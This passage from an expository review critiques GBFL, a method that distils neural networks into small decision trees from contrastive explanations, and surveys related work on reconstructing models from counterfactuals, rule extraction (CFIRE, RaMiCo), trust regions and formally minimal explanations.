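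On Sky Survey the fault, if there is one, doesn't change the ranking, because a properly distilled tree would presumably behave like the ordinary tree, which GBFL beats by almost 18 points. On Waveform the network's predictions differ more from the true labels, so the ordinary tree is a poorer substitute for a properly distilled one, and GBFL's lead over distillation is uncertain.

The distilled tree's 48.6% on Credit Card is below the 50% expected from a coin flip on a two-class task. The other accuracies for this dataset are also puzzling, because every model in the benchmark, including the network at 69.4%, does worse than a program that always chooses the larger class. The task is to predict whether credit-card clients in Taiwan will default, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016). OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024)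 lists 23,364 clients in one class and 6,636 in the other, so always choosing the larger class would be right 77.88% of the time.

Pedapati and colleagues may have balanced the classes before training, though they do not mention it. Always predicting the same class would then be 50% accurate, and the black box's 69.4% would be a reasonable result. If they kept the original proportions, the black box is less accurate than always predicting the more common class, and its explanations would be of little interest to a bank.

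The consistency scores also seem to come from far fewer inputs than the datasets contain. A quarter of Credit Card is 7,500 clients, but ten of its twelve consistency scores (counting PP and PN separately) are within 0.01 percentage points of a whole number of inputs out of 199. For example, 7.03% is 14 out of 199 and 74.87% is 149. Each score would have about a 4% probability of fitting that closely by chance. Averages over five splits would not normally give such values either, so the scores probably come from a single set of 199 inputs. Finding PPs and PNs takes thousands of calls to the black box per input, which would be a good reason to use a sample.

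If so, GBFL's lead over the distilled tree on Credit Card is 14 inputs to 9, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead on PNs is much less likely to be, at 149 inputs to 103 for the next best tree.

All eight consistency scores for Diabetes also match whole-number counts out of 192. The preprint of *Learning Global Transparent Models from Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists 480,559 records for Diabetes, a quarter of which would be about 120,000. But 192 is exactly a quarter of 768, the number of records in the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, a popular small benchmark. The match may be a coincidence, or the table may report results for a dataset other than the one listed.

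The t-tests are limited evidence that such differences are real. They use only five splits, and the training sets overlap heavily, so the results are not independent and a standard t-test tends to overstate the certainty of a difference. The published table gives only averages, so readers can't see how much the scores varied.

The height limit of five may also have favored GBFL. Pedapati and colleagues conclude that it did not hold the rivals back, because cross-validation chose a height below five for each of them. But if cross-validation selected heights for accuracy, as is usual, taller trees might have been more consistent without being more accurate. Height is also measured in questions, and one GBFL question can contain 18 comparisons, while a rival's contains one. It would be fairer to give each tree the same number of comparisons, which would allow the rivals to be much taller.

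### Is the test circular?

The third reviewer called the comparison questionable because GBFL builds its clauses from PPs and PNs, which also define the score. GBFL should therefore score well.

Like GBFL, the augmented tree learned from the PPs and PNs, but it scored below GBFL on five of the six datasets and below the ordinary tree on five. On Sky Survey, it met the PN condition for 12.16% of inputs, against 44.01% for the ordinary tree. Access to the explanations is therefore not enough to get a high score, so turning them into clauses must contribute something to GBFL's scores.

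The augmented tree may fail because it is too small to separate an input and its PP, which share a class, from the PN, which belongs to another class but is often very close by. If all three points fall in the same leaf, the tree gives them the majority class, which is wrong for the PN. A GBFL clause already contains the boundary between the input and its PN, so a tree can draw that boundary with one split. If this explanation is right, GBFL's advantage depends on keeping the trees small, and a taller augmented tree might catch up.

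The objection is stronger if Pedapati and colleagues computed the score on the same inputs they used to build the clauses. They define the score over a dataset $D$, the same letter they use for the training set, and do not say which inputs they scored. Judging by the Diabetes counts, they may have used a held-out quarter of the data. If so, the score properly tested whether GBFL generalised to new PPs and PNs.

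Even then, the same software produced both the clauses and the test points, with the same base values and the same bias toward small changes. The third and fourth reviewers pointed out that an input can have several PPs or PNs of similar quality that involve different features. For example, a rejected applicant might win approval with either a higher salary or a longer credit history. The software returns only one of these PNs and the score doesn't count the other, so a tree could pass while contradicting an equally good explanation. Scoring the trees on counterfactuals from a different method would show whether they had learned where the network changes its decision or only the changes this software tends to find.

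## Whether local explanations add up to a global account

Pedapati and colleagues first tested GBFL in a February 2020 preprint, where they measured only accuracy. They trained a simple learner, either a logistic regression or a decision tree, once on the original features and once on the clauses:

| Task | Black box | Simple learner | Black-box accuracy | Learner on original features | Learner on clauses |
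|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Survey | random forest | logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sky Survey, star or galaxy | random forest | logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sky Survey, galaxy or quasar | random forest | logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sky Survey, quasar or galaxy | random forest | logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Credit Card | random forest | logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
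| WDBC | neural network | decision tree | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Higgs Boson | neural network | decision tree | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Waveform | neural network | decision tree | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The clauses gave higher accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, tied on WDBC and lost on Waveform. Four of the six wins come from Sky Survey, so the gain covers three datasets out of five. (The preprint lists galaxies against quasars twice, with different accuracies. One of those rows is probably stars against quasars.)

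Pedapati and colleagues concluded that researchers could use this accuracy to grade an explanation method. Checking explanations one at a time can't do that, because every valid PP keeps the class and every valid PN changes it. They also warned that outsiders might learn how a proprietary black box works from a readable model that is nearly as accurate.

The preprint has no control experiment to support the idea of grading. The clauses improved logistic regression in all five comparisons, but decision trees in only one of three. A logistic regression on the original features adds up weighted values and cannot represent thresholds or combinations of conditions. The clauses supply both, so clauses drawn at random might have helped too. A decision tree already makes its own thresholds and combinations. Pedapati and colleagues also saw larger gains where the black box was further ahead of the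 simple learner, but the black box was furthest ahead on Waveform, where the clauses lowered the score by five points.

The gain does not recur in the final paper, where every black box is a neural network and every learner is a small tree.

### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Later work supports the warning about proprietary models. The closest counterfactual to an input lies where the model's prediction changes, so a collection of counterfactuals traces the boundary between the classes. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) copied small neural networks using 400 queries and counterfactuals for only the rejected inputs. On four datasets, the copies matched the originals on 94% to 99% of test inputs.

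The 99% figure was measured on the credit-card default data that GBFL also used. On that data, GBFL's tree can have matched its network on at most 76% of inputs. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, and the copy is another neural network that people can't interpret. Still, counterfactuals seem to contain more information about a model than a small tree retains.

Dissanayake and Dutta also worked out how fast the copy improves. For a model with $d$ features and a smooth, convex boundary, the expected share of disagreements after $n$ counterfactuals shrinks in proportion to

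$$
n^{-2/(d-1)} .
$$

With three features, twice as many counterfactuals halve the error. With 21 features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) proved in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that closest counterfactuals are enough to recover the predictions of a decision tree or random forest exactly, over all possible inputs. In the worst case, the number of counterfactuals required grows exponentially with the number of features the model uses.

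So local explanations can, in principle, be enough to reconstruct the whole model. But the proof by Khouna and colleagues assumes that the copier chooses the inputs and that each counterfactual is the closest one. GBFL has one explanation per training example, its search doesn't guarantee the closest point, and it has to fit what it learns into a small tree.

### One input, several explanations

GBFL uses one PP and one PN per input, although several may be equally good. The fourth NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Pedapati and colleagues asked which PN is closer to the input if one changes the age by five years and the other changes the income by $3,000. Years and dollars have no common scale, so the answer depends on how the user weighs them. The reviewer thought the authors' reply only half answered the question, and suggested testing how the results change with several PPs and PNs per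 input.

The choice of PN can make a clause wrong. Suppose the earlier applicant earns 50,000 and has four years of credit history, and the black box approves anyone who earns at least 60,000 or has at least ten years of history. If the software returns the PN with the higher salary, GBFL's clause limits the salary to under 60,000 and ignores credit history. The clause can therefore cover someone the black box approves, such as an applicant who earns 50,000 and has twelve years of history. A clause with both limits would exclude him. Other applicants' clauses may supply the missing limit, but only if the software returns the PN with the longer credit history for some of them.

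### Choosing among explainers that disagree

Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, measured how this affects a global account. Their method, CFIRE, starts from attributions, local explanations that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It handles each class separately:

1. For each input that the black box puts in the class, list the features with more than 1% of the total attribution.
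2. Find sets of features that occur together in at least 1% of these lists. If a set can grow without losing any of its inputs, keep the larger version.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box, in those features alone, around the inputs whose lists contain it. If the box also takes in inputs from other classes, split it with a decision tree.
4. Select a few boxes that together cover the inputs in the class.

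Each box is a rule that, like a GBFL clause, gives a range for each of several features. GBFL uses the explanations to choose both the features and the ends of the ranges. CFIRE uses them only to choose the features, and gets the ranges from the data and the black box's predictions. CFIRE runs the whole procedure with three explainers (LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients) and keeps the rules that best match the black box.

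Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They scored the rules against the networks' predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here penalises both wrong predictions and inputs that no rule covers. Average F1 ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 and was at least 0.75 on 11 datasets. The average number of rules ranged from about 3 to 35.

On the breast-cancer data that GBFL used under the name WDBC, CFIRE needed 3.3 rules on average for an F1 of 0.88. These rules are not necessarily easier to read than GBFL's 30-condition clause, because the rule count leaves out the number of conditions in each rule, and step 2 favours larger sets of features. The number of conditions made GBFL's clauses hard to read.

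Müller and colleagues compared CFIRE with two other rule-based methods, Anchors and CEGA, but not with GBFL. Given the same number of rules, CFIRE had a higher F1 than Anchors on 13 datasets. Without that limit, Anchors did better on eight, using roughly twice as many rules.

The choice of explainer made a large difference. Müller and colleagues counted a rule set as a failure if its precision was no better than chance or if it had no rule for some class. Used alone, KernelSHAP failed on 95 of the 700 networks, LIME on 50 and Integrated Gradients on 26. Choosing among the three reduced the failures to 13. On the Ionosphere dataset, KernelSHAP produced an adequate rule set for only 1 of the 50 networks and Integrated Gradients for 44.

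Two successful rule sets can give different accounts of the same network. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, the rules from LIME identify non-donors by the total amount they have given, while those from Integrated Gradients use the times since their first and last donations. Their F1 scores are 0.899 and 0.895, which gives an auditor almost no reason to prefer either account. This is a problem for the 2020 proposal to grade explanations by the accuracy of the rules built from them. It also raises Rudin's objection that a proxy can match a model's predictions while using different features.

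Müller and colleagues checked the rules against the local explanations by measuring the share of features in the applicable rules that the explainer had also marked as important. They did this only for inputs on which the rules and the network agreed. The average was about 70% or more on every dataset and at least 85% on seven. This is the closest they came to testing CFIRE's local consistency, though they compared lists of features instead of predictions on altered inputs. As with GBFL, a good score is partly a result of the method's design, because CFIRE takes its features from the same explainer.

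### Rules that change one feature

Combining explanations can produce long rules. Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, avoid them by changing one feature at a time. Their method, RaMiCo, pairs an input from one class with an input from another and copies a single feature value from the second into the first. If the black box's prediction changes, RaMiCo records the old and new values. It then averages all records that have the same feature and the same change of class. For example, three records in which age rises from 30 to 35, 32 to 38 and 28 to 33 become the single rule that raising age from about 30 to about 35 changes the class.

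The pairs come from inputs near the boundary between classes, typical members of each class, and random draws. In tests on decision trees, RaMiCo produced an average of 24 to 119 rules, depending on the dataset and the number of pairs. Each global rule involves one feature, but to explain a particular input, the software collects the records from similar inputs and may combine several features.

Gagliardi and colleagues measure fidelity by applying the change in a rule to an input and checking whether the black box switches from the first class to the second as stated, rather than by the share of matching predictions. They report an average fidelity of 73.7% for RaMiCo on neural networks and boosted trees, compared with 61.3% for LORE, a method that builds local rules, and 70.2% for rules from a decision tree that imitates the black box. They did not compare RaMiCo with GBFL. GBFL's local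 consistency score would not apply to RaMiCo's rules, which give no prediction for an unchanged input.

RaMiCo's results ranged from 94% for a neural network on one industrial dataset to 45% for one on data about telephone customers who cancel their contracts. A single change sometimes does not alter a prediction. Averaging can also produce a value that has no effect. For example, if a prediction changes when the age falls from 40 to 20 or rises from 40 to 60, the average new age is 40, the same as the original. Gagliardi and colleagues recommend splitting a rule when its records vary too much, which adds rules.

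### Checking each rule against every past prediction

In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) make each local rule agree with the global model on all past data, instead of building a global model from local rules. If a rule explains an applicant's rejection, the model must have rejected every past applicant who meets the rule's conditions. To keep the rule short, the software looks for the fewest conditions that exclude everyone the model approved. On credit-risk data from FICO, a credit-scoring company, each explanation took seconds to compute.

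The invented bank from the first section shows the benefit of allowing no exceptions to a rule. The method rules out "Rents a home, so reject" because the black box approved ten renters, even though the home-ownership proxy scored well with such exceptions. It allows "Earns less than 60,000, so reject."

The guarantee covers only past applicants. A new applicant could meet the conditions of one rule for approval and another for rejection, even though nobody in the records does. Rudin and Shaposhnik's method also produces a separate rule for each person, so a reader who wants a global account still has to combine these rules.

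### How far an explanation holds

A local explanation can be right about one input and wrong about another a short distance away. GBFL limits the reach of its clauses with Δ, a single number of grid steps for the whole dataset. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, calculate a separate limit for each explanation. Let $f_{x_0}(x)$ measure how well the explanation of an input $x_0$ matches the black box at another input $x$, and let $\theta$ be the lowest acceptable match. They look for the largest $w$ such that

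$$
f_{x_0}(x)\ge\theta\quad\text{for every }x\text{ with }|x_j-x_{0,j}|\le w\text{ on all features }j.
$$

These inputs form a box around $x_0$, called the trust region. The software can't check every point in the box, so it samples points and queries the black-box model at each. If all of them pass, it tries a larger box, and if any fails, it tries a smaller one.

The certificate is therefore probabilistic. If the explanation fails in a share $q$ of the box, the chance that $Q$ uniformly random samples all miss the failures is

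$$
(1-q)^Q\le e^{-qQ}.
$$

With 1,000 samples, the chance of missing every failure is about 0.004% if the explanation fails in 1% of the box, but 37% if it fails in 0.1%. Sampling can easily miss a small region of failures, even if many real applicants fall in it. Dhurandhar and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling more heavily around the worst matches found so far.

A similar test could replace Δ in GBFL. The software would extend a clause only while the black-box model kept giving the original class, which would require more queries. The box has the same half-width in every direction, so an applicant just below a salary threshold would get a tiny box even if her debt could vary widely without changing her class. GBFL's clauses, however, can be narrow on salary and wide on debt.

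Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest using the size of trust regions to compare explanation methods. Unlike the accuracy test of February 2020, this comparison wouldn't depend on a second model trained on the explanations.

### What a computer can find with a guarantee

The PPs and PNs that GBFL finds may contain unnecessary features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies when a computer can efficiently guarantee that an explanation contains none. One kind of explanation it covers, the sufficient reason, resembles a PP. It is a set of features that, when held fixed, preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability while the other features vary. A PP guarantees less, because it only requires the black box to predict the same class at one point.

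For a set of features $S$, the local score of an input $x$ is the probability that a random input $z$ with the same values on $S$ gets the same prediction, and the global score is its average over all inputs:

$$
v_x(S)=\Pr_z\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big),\qquad v(S)=\mathbb E_x\big[v_x(S)\big].
$$

The task is to find a set that reaches the chosen score and stops reaching it if any features are removed. Suppose a black box approves anyone who has a high salary or owns a home, and that half of applicants have a high salary and half own a home, independently. The scores are:

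| Features kept fixed | Local score for a renter with a high salary | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 62.5% |
| home ownership | 50% | 75% |
| salary | 100% | 75% |
| both | 100% | 100% |

Fixing home ownership lowers the renter's local score from 75% to 50%, because renters are less likely to get approval. But Bassan and colleagues proved that the global score never falls when a feature is added. A program using global scores can therefore start with all the features and remove them one at a time until no more can be removed, and the result is guaranteed to be minimal. With local scores, the program may stop at a set that still contains unnecessary features.

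When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. But finding a minimal local reason for a neural network or a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The same difference between local and global holds for contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that can change the prediction and which resemble PNs.

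Minimal global reasons need not be unique, however. In the example, if the required score is 75%, salary alone and home ownership alone are each minimal reasons. Bassan and colleagues showed that the number of minimal sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Two auditors could therefore produce guaranteed-minimal lists for the same model that share no features. An auditor would still need a model like GBFL's tree to see the thresholds or combinations that lead to a rejection, because neither list would contain them.
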